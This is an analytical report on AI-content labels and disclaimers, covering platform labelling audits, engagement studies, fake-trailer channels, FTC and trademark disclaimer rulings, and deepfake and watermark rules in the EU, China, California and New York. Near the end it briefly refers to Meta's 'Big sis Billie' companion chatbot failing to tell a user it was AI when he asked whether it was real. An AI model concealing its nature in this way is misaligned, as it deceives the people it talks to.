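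A creator can also have both innocent and self-interested reasons for not disclosing AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a creator who made finance posts for Instagram and used AI to extend pictures to fit the page. The creator hadn't disclosed this because the edits seemed too minor, but also feared that people would see an AI label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. The researchers interviewed only two creators, so the interviews can't show how common either reason is.

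*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only eight of the 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI use gave creators a label to apply. Of the four platforms in the audit, X doesn't require creators to label anything, and Instagram requires labels on realistic AI-made video and sound but not on pictures. Someone who posts an AI-made photograph of a flooded city can therefore leave it unlabelled on either platform without breaking its labelling rules, whatever EU law may require.

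Weak software explains many of the missing labels, but probably not all. In the upload test, the software labelled 61% of files without help from the uploader, but only 33% of the high-risk deepfakes had a label from any source. People may have deliberately removed the marks from some deepfakes. Others may have come from tools that don't mark their files, or lost their marks when somebody copied them from another platform. The age of the posts could also account for some of the difference, because platforms label recent uploads more often than older ones. The share labelled on YouTube rose sharply after it introduced a new detection system in May 2026. The audit can't separate these causes, and only deliberate removal involves a wish to hide that a post is a deepfake.

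Even better software would sometimes label genuine photographs, because once a file has lost its marks, detection relies on the picture alone. YouTube lets creators remove labels added by its new system, but not those based on more reliable signals. This helps people whose real footage was mislabeled, but it also helps anyone trying to pass off a fake as real.

### What a label costs in views and likes

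Uploaders would have no reason to hide labels that did them no harm. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), in *Made with AI*, examined engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced its disclosure rule, ran eight experiments, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. The Science Says newsletter's summary of the research, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, reports that the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and that likes fell by 7 to 8%.

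Carney and colleagues found that the loss came from people feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had put in less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain it. A disclosure that implied more effort reduced the loss. This suggests that part of the appeal had depended on the belief that a person had worked hard on the post. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two smaller experiments, with 325 and 371 people, that used Instagram profiles. According to Copenhagen Business School's summary, labels reduced engagement with identical content, most of all for emotional posts, which rely most on a sense of connection.

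A loss of 7 or 8% is much smaller than the loss of a third that a label caused for the fake news clip in the invented example. But it is an average over ordinary posts, most of which don't depend on fooling anyone. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* studies virtual influencers, AI-generated characters that recommend products as a human influencer would, which come closer to a product that sells by resemblance. In its field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, disclosing that the character was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched for three seconds, especially when the character looked very realistic. The seller's model predicts this, since a closer resemblance lets more people mistake the character for a person.

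The effect reversed among consumers who had dealt with virtual influencers before. In that group, very realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less humanlike ones. These people may have enjoyed the characters as convincing imitations, as in case C.

Other studies of real platforms have had mixed results. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large video platform before and after it introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes fell for AI-made videos overall, but labelled ones did better than unlabelled ones. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok.

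Both results come from comparing posts by different people. Creators who label their work may also make better videos, which would hide any loss of audience caused by the label. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan to address this problem. The virtual influencer experiment avoids it by assigning disclosure at random, so it is better evidence that a label can shrink a seller's audience. Nobody seems to have measured how much a label reduces the audience for a fake flood or a fake confession.

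### The fake film trailers

Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, allow a rare comparison of the same sellers with and without a clear label. Both made trailers for forthcoming films by combining old footage with AI-made scenes. According to Fast Company's *YouTube is Cracking Down on Fake Movie Trailers* (2025), Screen Culture had 1.4 million subscribers and a team of a dozen editors. KH Studio's January 2025 trailer for *Avatar: Fire and Ash* contained nothing from the actual film, but it had 3.5 million views by early April.

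Both channels warned viewers that these were only "concept trailers". But the warning was below the video, under the view count and many hashtags, so people saw it, if at all, after they had clicked and the channel had gained a view. A disclaimer there can correct everyone who reads it and still lose the seller almost no views, whereas the same words in the title would warn people before they clicked.

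In March 2025, after the trade publication Deadline investigated fake trailers, YouTube stopped both channels from earning advertising revenue. Its spokesman Jack Malon told Fast Company that YouTube doesn't allow creators to earn money from videos whose titles or descriptions mislead people about what they will see. TechSpot reported that by May YouTube had done the same to two more channels, Screen Trailers and Royal Trailer.

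Screen Culture and KH Studio then added "fan trailer" to their titles, and YouTube let them earn money again. They later dropped the words, according to *YouTube Finally Shuts Down Established Deceptive Fake Trailer Makers*. On 18 December 2025 YouTube confirmed that it had deleted both channels, whose videos had more than a billion views combined (Android Authority, *Sick of fake AI movie trailers on YouTube?*, 2025). In TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*, Malon said the channels had made the necessary corrections, then returned to clear violations once they were earning again.

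The best evidence for the prediction is that the channels displayed the label prominently when leaving it out cost them income, and removed it when the income returned. But this evidence comes from only two channels, and nobody has published view counts for their videos with and without "fan trailer" in the title. YouTube's statement also mentions spam and misleading titles or descriptions in general, and it was journalists who connected the deletion with the missing words.

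Other channels kept the labels and stayed on YouTube. Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers* names three that had published trailers for *Fast X: Part 2*, a film that apparently had no script yet. Most of those videos had "concept" or "fan trailer" in their titles. People evidently watch some fake trailers knowing what they are, and KH Studio made trailers for films that will never exist, such as a *Titanic* sequel in which Jack returns. A channel with honest titles may therefore lose viewers who want a first look at a real film but keep those who enjoy imagining one.

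Several film studios could have had the fake trailers taken down on copyright grounds, but Deadline found that they had instead asked YouTube for the advertising revenue. TechSpot adds that the fakes gave the studios' real films free publicity. YouTube also gains from popular videos, and in Wu and colleagues' model, a platform that earns from views can have reason to be lenient about concealment. YouTube acted only after a news investigation drew attention to the channels.

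### When a clip leaves the place where everyone knows

Sora, OpenAI's video platform, is unusual because everything on it was AI-made, so a video's presence there served as a label. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some users wrote that they had momentarily forgotten they were watching AI. One had been wondering what the people in a house would think before remembering that there were no people. Others flinched or looked away when something exploded. They all knew the videos were AI-made, but they didn't always keep that in mind while watching.

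Commenters also expected the videos to deceive people elsewhere. One predicted that viewers would think a clip was real once somebody removed its watermark, and another guessed that 80% of people on Facebook would believe a video. Clips shared this way would fall under case B. But these were guesses, and people who pride themselves on spotting fakes may underestimate everyone else. Shen and colleagues studied only English comments, excluding very short ones, on videos with at least ten comments, so their data can't show how many Sora users forgot or how many clips fooled anyone elsewhere.

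A visible watermark could warn people who see a copy, but some uploaders remove it. Five of the ten AI tools in the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues put a visible watermark on their files. In the examined sample, only 31 of the 141 posts made with AI or 3D graphics had any visible notice in the picture. Some of the other 110 may have come from tools that add no watermark, so the difference between the two shares doesn't measure removal. Fourteen of the 31 had only Google's small Gemini symbol in a corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise as a notice about AI.

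Hidden marks don't reliably make up for this, because most of them are lost when a file is uploaded. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file that users download.

### Views and beliefs

None of these audits can show whether a missing label changed what anyone believed. Some people who saw a deepfake with 160,000 views will have recognized it as fake, and others will have scrolled on without taking in what it showed, so the missing label made no difference to them. Judging by the experiments, many of those who were fooled would have been fooled even with a label.

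In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a label reduced belief in the pictured event by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a label worked equally well on a deepfake in a real feed, and every view came from a different person, leaving it off a post with 160,000 views would increase total belief by roughly as much as fully convincing 14,000 people. The true figure is probably lower, because people watch some videos more than once and pay less attention in a feed than in an experiment. However, the implied authenticity effect would raise the figure, since an unlabelled fake may seem more genuine as labels become common.

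To measure the effect of labels directly, a platform would have to withhold them from a random group of users and later ask those users what they believed. Outside researchers can't do that, and they can't easily count the labels either, because the data that platforms provide for research doesn't record which posts have them. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect that information from the sites.

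## Court and agency rulings on when a disclaimer is enough

Researchers can't easily tell how an AI label affects the beliefs of people scrolling past it. Regulators and judges have faced a similar problem for decades in deciding whether disclaimers on packages, advertisements and T-shirts were enough, often with the help of consumer surveys. But a ruling shows only what a court or agency accepted, which also depends on legal rules and on who had to prove what.

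### Qualifying a claim and contradicting it

If a shop advertises "free delivery" and a note beside the words reads "on orders over $50", the note narrows the offer, and a customer who reads both understands the terms. If the note instead reads "delivery costs $8", the headline is false. *.com Disclosures* (FTC, 2013), the FTC staff's guidance on online advertising, draws this distinction. It says that a disclosure can limit a claim but "cannot cure a false claim", so an advertiser whose disclosure contradicts an important claim has to change the claim. A later FTC guide for businesses is slightly softer, saying that a disclaimer alone usually isn't enough to remedy a false claim.

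The FTC judges what an advertisement claims by its net impression. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) told Congress that it considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print may therefore not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. A seller can also break the law by deceiving someone at first contact, even if that person learns the truth before paying. The fake-trailer channels on YouTube gained their views in much the same way, since people could read "concept trailer" only after they had clicked.

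The FTC doesn't hold a company responsible for every misunderstanding. A baker in Ohio can sell Danish pastry even if a few people think it all comes from Denmark. When a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. A disclaimer clear enough for most adults could therefore be inadequate on a product aimed at young children.

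The FTC has to show only that an advertisement was likely to mislead, not that it deceived anyone. It can often decide what an advertisement implies by reading it, and uses surveys when the meaning is less obvious, so a finding of deception is sometimes the commissioners' own judgement of what people would believe. FTC staff guidance from 2013 sets a more demanding test for disclosures, which must actually reach consumers, whatever the size of the type. The staff advised advertisers not to run an advertisement on a platform where they can't make a necessary disclosure clear.

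The FTC (2016) also applies the net impression test to an advertisement's format, which matters for advertisements that look like articles. Many of the labels that Amazeen and Wojdynski tested would probably fail that test, since few readers recognised the labelled article as an advertisement.

### Remedies without evidence

Homeopathy treats symptoms with tiny doses of substances that, in larger amounts, cause similar symptoms in healthy people. Makers dilute many products so much that nobody can detect the original ingredient. American shops sell them beside ordinary medicines in similar boxes, and that resemblance is probably part of their appeal.

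In 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a guide that let companies sell homeopathic products without proving they worked, but required each label to state at least one use, such as relieving colds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), however, requires scientific evidence for health claims. In *Comments of the Staff of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the FTC's staff pointed out that a company could break the FTC's rules by following the FDA's. They asked the FDA to withdraw the guide, stop requiring labels to state a use, or require evidence for the stated use.

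The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Marketing Claims for OTC Homeopathic Drugs* (2016) offered sellers of these over-the-counter products a way out. The FTC considers unsupported claims for them likely to mislead, but accepts that a claim may not be deceptive if the seller effectively tells consumers two things:

1. There is no scientific evidence that the product works.
2. The claims rest only on theories of homeopathy from the 1700s that most modern medical experts don't accept.

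A disclosure has to stand out and appear close to the claim, and the seller may need to make it part of the claim. Sellers shouldn't undercut it with customer endorsements or other praise.

The FTC rejected milder disclaimers for homeopathic products. Saying that a product follows traditional homeopathic theories could make its claims more credible, since many people don't know what homeopathy is. Saying that the FDA hasn't evaluated the product isn't enough, because dietary supplements carry a similar notice and their makers must still have evidence for their claims. Even "not supported by scientific evidence" doesn't convey how weak the basis is, so the FTC thought sellers would probably also have to explain that modern medicine rejects homeopathy.

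The FTC conceded that there is an "inherent contradiction" in claiming that a product works while disclosing that no scientific evidence supports the claim. It warned that many such disclosures might fail, and advised sellers to survey consumers. A health claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and the disclosure contradicts that, even though "relieves flu symptoms" and "there is no evidence that this works" can both be true, since an untested remedy might work. Under the 2013 guidance, a seller whose disclosure contradicts a claim should change the claim. Few companies would want to print a full rewrite on the front of a box, such as "Some people have believed since the 1700s that this relieves flu, but no scientific evidence supports them".

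The FTC had legal reasons to allow a disclaimer it doubted. At an agency workshop (FTC, 2015), the lawyer Paul Rubin argued that the First Amendment strongly disfavours banning commercial claims when a disclaimer could prevent deception. He cited *Pearson v. Shalala*, in which a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to health claims. The FTC described its policy as consistent with the First Amendment. Its decision to allow a disclaimer is therefore weak evidence that the disclaimer works.

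### What the consumer research measured

The FTC had commissioned a test of homeopathic packages four years earlier. In *Effects of Exposure to Packages of Several Homeopathic Products on Consumer Take-Away*, Hastak (2012) showed each participant three-dimensional images of one of ten packages. About 175 people saw each package, and all of them had bought a remedy of that type in the past year. Some saw a package identical or nearly identical to the one on sale. Others saw a version with the word "homeopathic" enlarged, or with a notice in red letters at the bottom of the back panel, such as "This product has not been shown to relieve cold symptoms".

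Participants then said whether they believed that a government agency like the FDA had approved the product as effective, and whether the maker had tested it on people to show that it worked. To correct for people who agree with almost any statement, Hastak also asked about an invented endorsement from the American Medical Association and subtracted the share who believed it. The table gives the results after that subtraction.

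| Product | Believed the FDA approved it: original package | With notice | Believed the maker tested it: original package | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similasan (children's colds) | 28.6% | 18.9% | 30.3% | 26.3% |
| Oscillococcinum (flu) | 19.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |
| Arnica 30X (pain) | 10.3% | 7.4% | 22.8% | 22.9% |

Averaged over the three products, the notice cut false belief in FDA approval by about 42%, but false belief in testing by only 17%. The smaller effect on belief in testing is odd, because a statement that nobody has shown the product to work is more directly about testing than about government approval. The drop in false belief in testing was statistically significant only for Oscillococcinum. Printing "homeopathic" in larger type made more people notice the word, but it significantly reduced belief in FDA approval only for Similasan.

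Hastak couldn't tell whether people had missed the notice, misunderstood it or disregarded it. It was at the bottom of a back panel, where many had probably missed it, so the study is weak evidence about a prominent warning. He also didn't ask whether people thought the product worked, the belief most relevant to the FTC's "inherent contradiction". With or without the notice, about nine in ten said that the package had stated or implied something about relief. But a notice that the product "has not been shown to relieve" symptoms is itself a statement about relief, so some people may have been referring to the notice.

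The study didn't test either of the statements in the 2016 policy. The best support for the second one comes from two focus groups of eight people each, held in Baltimore in 2010. According to the FTC's staff, most participants couldn't distinguish homeopathic products from herbal ones, and many became more sceptical when the researchers explained the theory behind homeopathy. Similarly, people in Kuhn's experiment with the supposed psychic seemed to benefit from learning how the trick worked. But sixteen people in a guided discussion are weak evidence of how shoppers in a pharmacy would respond.

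The industry reported a more favourable result. Al Lorman, a lawyer for the American Association of Homeopathic Pharmacists, told the FTC's workshop that 24% of people believed the FDA approved homeopathic claims. When the association showed people labels with one of three disclaimers, the figure was between 1% and 8%. The figures came from separate surveys, and people in the first saw no labels, so the difference can't be attributed to the disclaimers alone. All three disclaimers also stated that the FDA hadn't reviewed the statements or uses on the label, which nearly gave people the answer to the survey's question. Buyers can know that the FDA hasn't reviewed a remedy's claims and still believe it cures colds.

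Sellers have since adopted versions of the stronger wording. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that the makers of Nerve Pain Away, a $19.99 spray, avoided a full FTC investigation partly by agreeing to add a disclosure to all their advertising. The group found the disclosure on the product's website but not in its infomercial, which had aired more than 2,000 times that year. HBW Insight's *OTC Homeopathy Group Revises Label Disclaimers In Light Of FTC Scrutiny* reports that the industry association also encouraged members to state that accepted medical evidence doesn't support their claims, and that the largest firms had already done so. These firms may have wanted protection from lawsuits, or found that the statement lost them few sales, in which case it probably persuaded few buyers.

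### "Not affiliated with"

U.S. trademark law protects a brand when buyers are likely to be confused about who made a product or whether the brand's owner approved it. A seller who uses another company's name or logo often adds a notice denying any connection. In *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?*, Beebe, Germano and Steckel (2026) trace how American courts came to distrust these notices.

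The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, let a vacuum-cleaner company quote the magazine *Consumer Reports* in its commercials, with a statement that the magazine didn't endorse the company. The court saw the disclaimer as a way to prevent confusion without silencing the advertiser. It was much stricter in *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987). Showtime, a television channel, had used slogans such as "SHOWTIME & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore." The court wasn't persuaded by Showtime's disclaimers and put a "heavy burden" on the channel to show that any revised material would significantly reduce confusion. Other appeals courts adopted the same approach. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Effective Disclaimer Required to Avoid Likelihood of Confusion* (2005), the Second Circuit later held that a court could stop a company from referring to Weight Watchers' "Points" on frozen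 food unless the company proved that its disclaimer worked.

The doubts in *Home Box Office* came partly from a survey by Jacoby and Raskopf, which Jacoby had carried out for a lawsuit between the National Football League and a maker of replica jerseys. Later courts cited *Home Box Office*, so much of the case law depends on this one survey. The survey asked whether the maker had to get permission. When the jersey had no notice, 58% said yes, compared with 59.1% when it had one. But the notice only said that the league hadn't authorised the jersey. Someone who read and believed it could still think that the law required permission, so the result doesn't show that the notice failed to inform people.

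Jacoby and Szybillo's *Why Disclaimers Fail* (1994) has a different weakness. Only 200 of their 600 doctors and pharmacists received a brochure with the disclaimer, which was in a footnote on the third of twelve pages. Another 200 received the brochure without the disclaimer, and the rest received it with the word "not" left out of the footnote. Beebe and colleagues report that the three groups' answers didn't differ significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the modest fall in wrong answers that Green and Armstrong reported from the same study. Jacoby and Szybillo concluded that a disclaimer that relies on a word like "not" is unlikely to work, but Beebe and colleagues think most readers didn't notice the footnote.

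To see how a notice works in online shopping, Beebe and colleagues had 800 Americans look at a product page on their phones. The page offered a fictional company's T-shirt with a logo that the University of Notre Dame no longer uses. Participants then said who put out the shirt and whether anyone else was affiliated with it or had approved it. The researchers counted participants as confused if they named Notre Dame.

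| Notice | Confused, first experiment | Confused, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 73% |
| Small print above the shirt | 29% | 28% |
| "NOTRE DAME LOGO USED WITHOUT PERMISSION" in bold on yellow | not tested | 36% |
| Small print, then a box to click confirming a longer statement | not tested | 9% |
| Small print, then typing out the longer statement | 8% | 3% |

Small print removed more than half of the confusion, a much better result than in the jersey survey. Courts usually look for confusion among at least 20% to 30% of buyers before they find infringement. Confusion was near that threshold with the small print and well below it with the click box. A disclaimer can therefore be legally sufficient even if one buyer in ten still believes something false.

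The click box probably worked better in this experiment than it would in a shop. The longer statement said that Notre Dame had not put out, approved or sponsored the shirt and had no connection with it. The questions that followed used nearly the same words, so participants could answer from memory. Beebe and colleagues also expect that shoppers might click without reading if such boxes were everywhere. They didn't ask whether participants still wanted the shirt. If most people want it for the logo, a seller could display the notice and lose few sales.

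Judges have also asked whether the law should protect some of these beliefs. In a dispute over clothes bearing old Penn State logos, Judge Matthew Brann observed that many buyers may assume the university must have approved the clothes because they think the law requires its approval. If courts find infringement because buyers believe this, they make the mistaken belief true. Brann suggested that a disclaimer could correct the belief instead.

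*Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a dog toy that parodied the whiskey's bottle and carried a tag denying any connection with the distillery. The Court refused the toy's maker a special free-speech defence because the company was using the parody as its own brand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that some survey respondents may say a parody is connected with a brand because they assume all parodies need permission. *Confusing?*, an article on the case by the consultancy Analysis Group, concludes that parties will have to design their surveys more carefully.

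### When the buyer knows and onlookers don't

Even a click box informs only the buyer. In case B, the buyer knows the truth but other people are misled, which trademark lawyers call post-sale confusion. *Au-Tomotive Gold v. Volkswagen* (2006) concerned car accessories with Volkswagen and Audi logos, sold in packaging that carried disclaimers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the disclaimers "do nothing to dispel post-purchase confusion", because people who saw the accessories without the packaging could not read the disclaimers.

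The court didn't need a survey to find that people can't read a missing notice. But its reasoning doesn't show how many onlookers thought about who made the accessories, or what harm a wrong guess did them. Beebe and colleagues are sceptical of the whole doctrine, arguing that courts usually justify it as a way to keep a brand rare, which benefits the brand's owner more than it protects anyone from a false belief.

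Trademark owners can also sue over dilution, the weakening of a famous brand by other uses of it, even when nobody is confused. One form is tarnishment, in which an unflattering association damages the brand's reputation. A disclaimer can't prevent this, and Beebe and colleagues suggest that it may even strengthen the association by mentioning both companies. Nor can a disclaimer help a politician whose reputation suffers from a fake that viewers know is fake. Beebe and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt dilution law, since it restricts speech that deceives nobody. That argument is stronger for a whiskey brand than for a person, because a false accusation can hurt a person in ways it can't hurt a company's logo.

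### Compulsory labels on political parody

Christopher Kohls makes satirical political videos with AI and posts them as "Mr Reagan". On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws against election deepfakes, which he had said made one of Kohls's videos illegal. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case.

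One of the laws, AB 2839, covered digitally made or altered content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. This included content that showed a candidate saying or doing something they hadn't, if it was likely to harm their reputation or their chances of election. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Parody and satire were exempt only if they carried a disclaimer, in a prescribed format, stating that the content had been digitally manipulated.

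In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge John Mendez struck down California's law on election deepfakes on 29 August 2025. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found the law too vague and broader than that interest required. He also found that it favoured some opinions over others, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. When he provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, he also found that it probably forced people to speak against their will.

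California had a reasonable reply to the complaint about parody. Its law required a label on a parody only if a reasonable person could mistake it for authentic, and viewers of such parodies have the most use for a label. But the maker had to guess in advance how a reasonable person would see the clip, and any recipient could sue after a wrong guess, so a cautious parodist would label everything.

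The prescribed message also suited parody poorly because it described how a clip was made but not why, which the word "parody" would have conveyed. Earlier tests found that people associate "manipulated" with misleading content, so the label could make an honest joke look like attempted fraud. Some satire also depends on the audience briefly believing it, which a notice at the start prevents. Lu and Yuan's experiment with deepfake parodies suggests that a disclaimer helps people recognise the joke, but it doesn't establish how much the disclaimer reduces their enjoyment.

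The ruling isn't evidence that labels on election deepfakes fail, because Mendez was deciding what California may require, and the state had to justify the law. In *Home Box Office*, the burden was on the company that wanted to use a disclaimer. Weak evidence about disclaimers therefore counted against a seller who offered one voluntarily, and would also count against a government that tried to require one.

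Earlier that August, Mendez had struck down the companion law, AB 2655, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The law would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where X, which had challenged the law, defended its victory in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. In March 2026, two free-speech groups urged the court to uphold the judgment, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (FIRE, 2026).

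## Watermark and disclosure rules measured against the evidence

The California election law that Judge Mendez struck down applied even to a satirist working alone. Broader rules on AI content mostly apply to companies that build AI tools and people who publish professionally. Regulators can find those groups more easily, but the rules miss many of the people who post deceptive clips.

### What the EU requires

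Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use AI systems in their work. A company that runs an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a picture with it is a deployer. Either can have duties even if it is based outside the EU, and open-source tools are not exempt.

Chatbot providers must make sure people know by the first exchange that they are dealing with AI. Providers of tools that generate text, pictures, sound or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a way to check for it. Deployers who publish a deepfake must tell viewers, in a form they can see or hear, that AI made or altered it. They must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes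 editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties but aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under them, a visible notice fails if people can easily overlook it, and one at the start of a video isn't enough if many viewers are likely to join later. The words "concept trailer" under a view count and a row of hashtags would probably fail.

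The Commission's test for a deepfake also protects more people than the FTC's test of what a reasonable person would understand. A publisher has to consider everyone likely to see an item, and the item can count as a deepfake even if it would fool only the children or elderly people among them.

The Act says people must get the information when they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when somebody decides to check the file. A provider can therefore comply fully even if nobody ever checks, although the Act's wording sounds as if every viewer should be told.

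These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose tools were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Deepfakes made before August never need a label. Rijsbosch's audit took place in August and September, so it shows how platforms labelled posts before the marking duty applied to existing tools.

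The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that don't sign it may face more requests for information.

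### Who the EU exempts

The largest exemption covers people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes "in their personal capacity" and spread them on social media. An earlier draft denied the exemption to published deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

Under the final guidelines, someone who regularly earns money from such clips or works for a campaign counts as a professional and has to label them. But a supporter who makes a fake confession at home and posts it without payment seems to be exempt, even in the week before an election. Other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply.

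The Act also has a lighter rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, which lets the maker disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" narrowly, so the lighter rule doesn't cover a clip whose nature might be unclear to its audience. A comedian can put the notice in the closing credits only if viewers would know they were watching a sketch without it.

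Article 50 doesn't apply to social media platforms that only distribute other people's content. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other interests, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that labels are therefore an expectation, not a direct duty.

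A less obvious exemption covers AI that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent. Lawmakers evidently accepted that disclosure would ruin a product designed to pass as something else.

### China, California and New York

The table compares the EU's rules with others. The dates are those set in the laws and their amendments.

| Rule | Start | Who must act | What an ordinary viewer gets |
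|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December for existing tools | AI providers | Nothing, unless someone checks the file or a platform adds a label |
| EU, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Professional users of AI | A visible or audible notice |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI providers, platforms and uploaders | A visible label |
| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | AI providers with over a million monthly users | A label if the maker chooses to add one |
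| New York, synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | Makers of advertisements | A notice in the advertisement |
| New York, companion chatbots | 5 November 2025 | Chatbot operators | A reminder at the start and every three hours |
| California, companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Chatbot operators | A notice if people might be misled; three-hourly reminders for known minors |

China's measures cover the most steps between the maker and the viewer. Providers must add visible labels and hidden marks, and people who post AI-made content must declare it, with no exemption for private individuals. Platforms must check for the hidden marks. They label a post as AI-made if they find one, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-made if they detect signs of it themselves. The measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. A user can ask a provider for a file without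 a visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

California's law requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound, but not in text. Providers offer users the option of a visible label, so someone who wants to deceive can decline it. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms to tell users, starting in 2027, when a file carries data about its origin, and bars them from knowingly removing that data.

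New York's rule on synthetic performers covers AI-made characters who seem to be human actors but don't resemble any identifiable performer. Whoever makes an advertisement with such a character has to disclose it if they know the character is synthetic. A first violation costs $1,000 and later ones $5,000 each. The rule exempts sound-only advertisements, and advertisements for films or games that use the character in the same way as the film or game does.

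For companion chatbots, the EU's approach is more flexible than New York's. The Commission thinks that one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots but that companions will probably need periodic reminders, because users can become attached to them. It doesn't set an interval for these reminders. It also wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about this. If Meta's "Big sis Billie" had followed that rule, it would have told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was AI each time he asked whether it was real.

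### Makers who need to fool their audience

In case A, a mark inside a file can help only if the maker uses a tool that adds marks, the mark survives copying and editing, and the platform reads it and shows a label. Suppose these steps succeed for 80%, 70% and 80% of fake clips, respectively. Then about 45% of the clips get a label. If a label corrects a quarter of a clip's viewers, as in the earlier invented example, the marks correct about 11% of all viewers.

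A determined deceiver can reduce the first or second share to zero by using a tool that adds no marks or by removing them. The 11% figure is therefore more realistic for careless uploaders than for skilled ones. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that it could be hard to decide who is liable when a bad actor strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely.

The EU relies on makers to add a visible notice, even though they lose by complying. Wu and colleagues' model of concealment suggests that a penalty can change this, but under Article 50 an exempt supporter posting from home faces no penalty, and small professional sellers face a low one. For example, a small channel with an annual turnover of €100,000 might earn €1,000 from an unlabelled fake clip. Because it is a small company, its fine would be capped at 3% of its turnover, or €3,000.

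Suppose also that a label which corrected every viewer would leave the clip earning €100, and that getting caught without one would leave it earning €80, before the fine. If q is the chance of getting caught, the channel expects to earn

1,000 × (1 − q) + q × (80 − 3,000)

from keeping quiet. That is more than €100 unless q is at least about 23%. If the label corrected only 36% of viewers, the clip would earn €676 with a label. Getting caught without one would leave a fifth less than that, about €541, before the fine, so a chance of about 9% would be enough to make labelling pay. Even that is a lot for authorities that have to find the clips among millions of posts. For a large company, the cap is high enough that even a small chance of a fine could matter.

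These rules work better on companies that would rather not break the law. An advertising agency, a broadcaster or a political consultant can be identified and fined, and gains little by leaving out a label. The fakes that most need a label are less likely to come from such companies.

### Copies that lose their labels

In case B, the maker may label a clip honestly, but the person who passes it on crops the label out. The EU's rule on deepfakes mostly doesn't apply to this person, because someone who only shares a clip and didn't use AI to make it isn't a deployer. The Commission merely encourages people who distribute content professionally to keep viewers informed.

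China and California have rules that fit this case better. China forbids malicious removal of the label, and California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping out data about a file's origin. Such data can help someone who sees the clip months later without its original caption. Neither rule guarantees that the marks will survive, since people can photograph a screen or use a platform too small for the law to cover. But the audit found that platforms removed most of the marks from test uploads, so rules that stop them from doing so address a real gap.

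### Audiences who already know

In case C, a notice tells people what they already know. A reminder every three hours can help long-standing companion users only by interrupting them or prompting them to reflect, and neither effect has been tested. California's companion law is better targeted here than New York's, because it requires a notice for adults only where a reasonable person might be misled, while requiring regular reminders for children.

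New York's rule on synthetic performers has a similar limit. In MediaScience's test, AI labels made no significant difference to which brand people chose. Actors and customers may still learn from the disclosures which companies have replaced human performers, and some may want to avoid those companies. But if an AI-made woman recommends a face cream, the buyer can't tell from the notice whether the cream works, which is the more important question.

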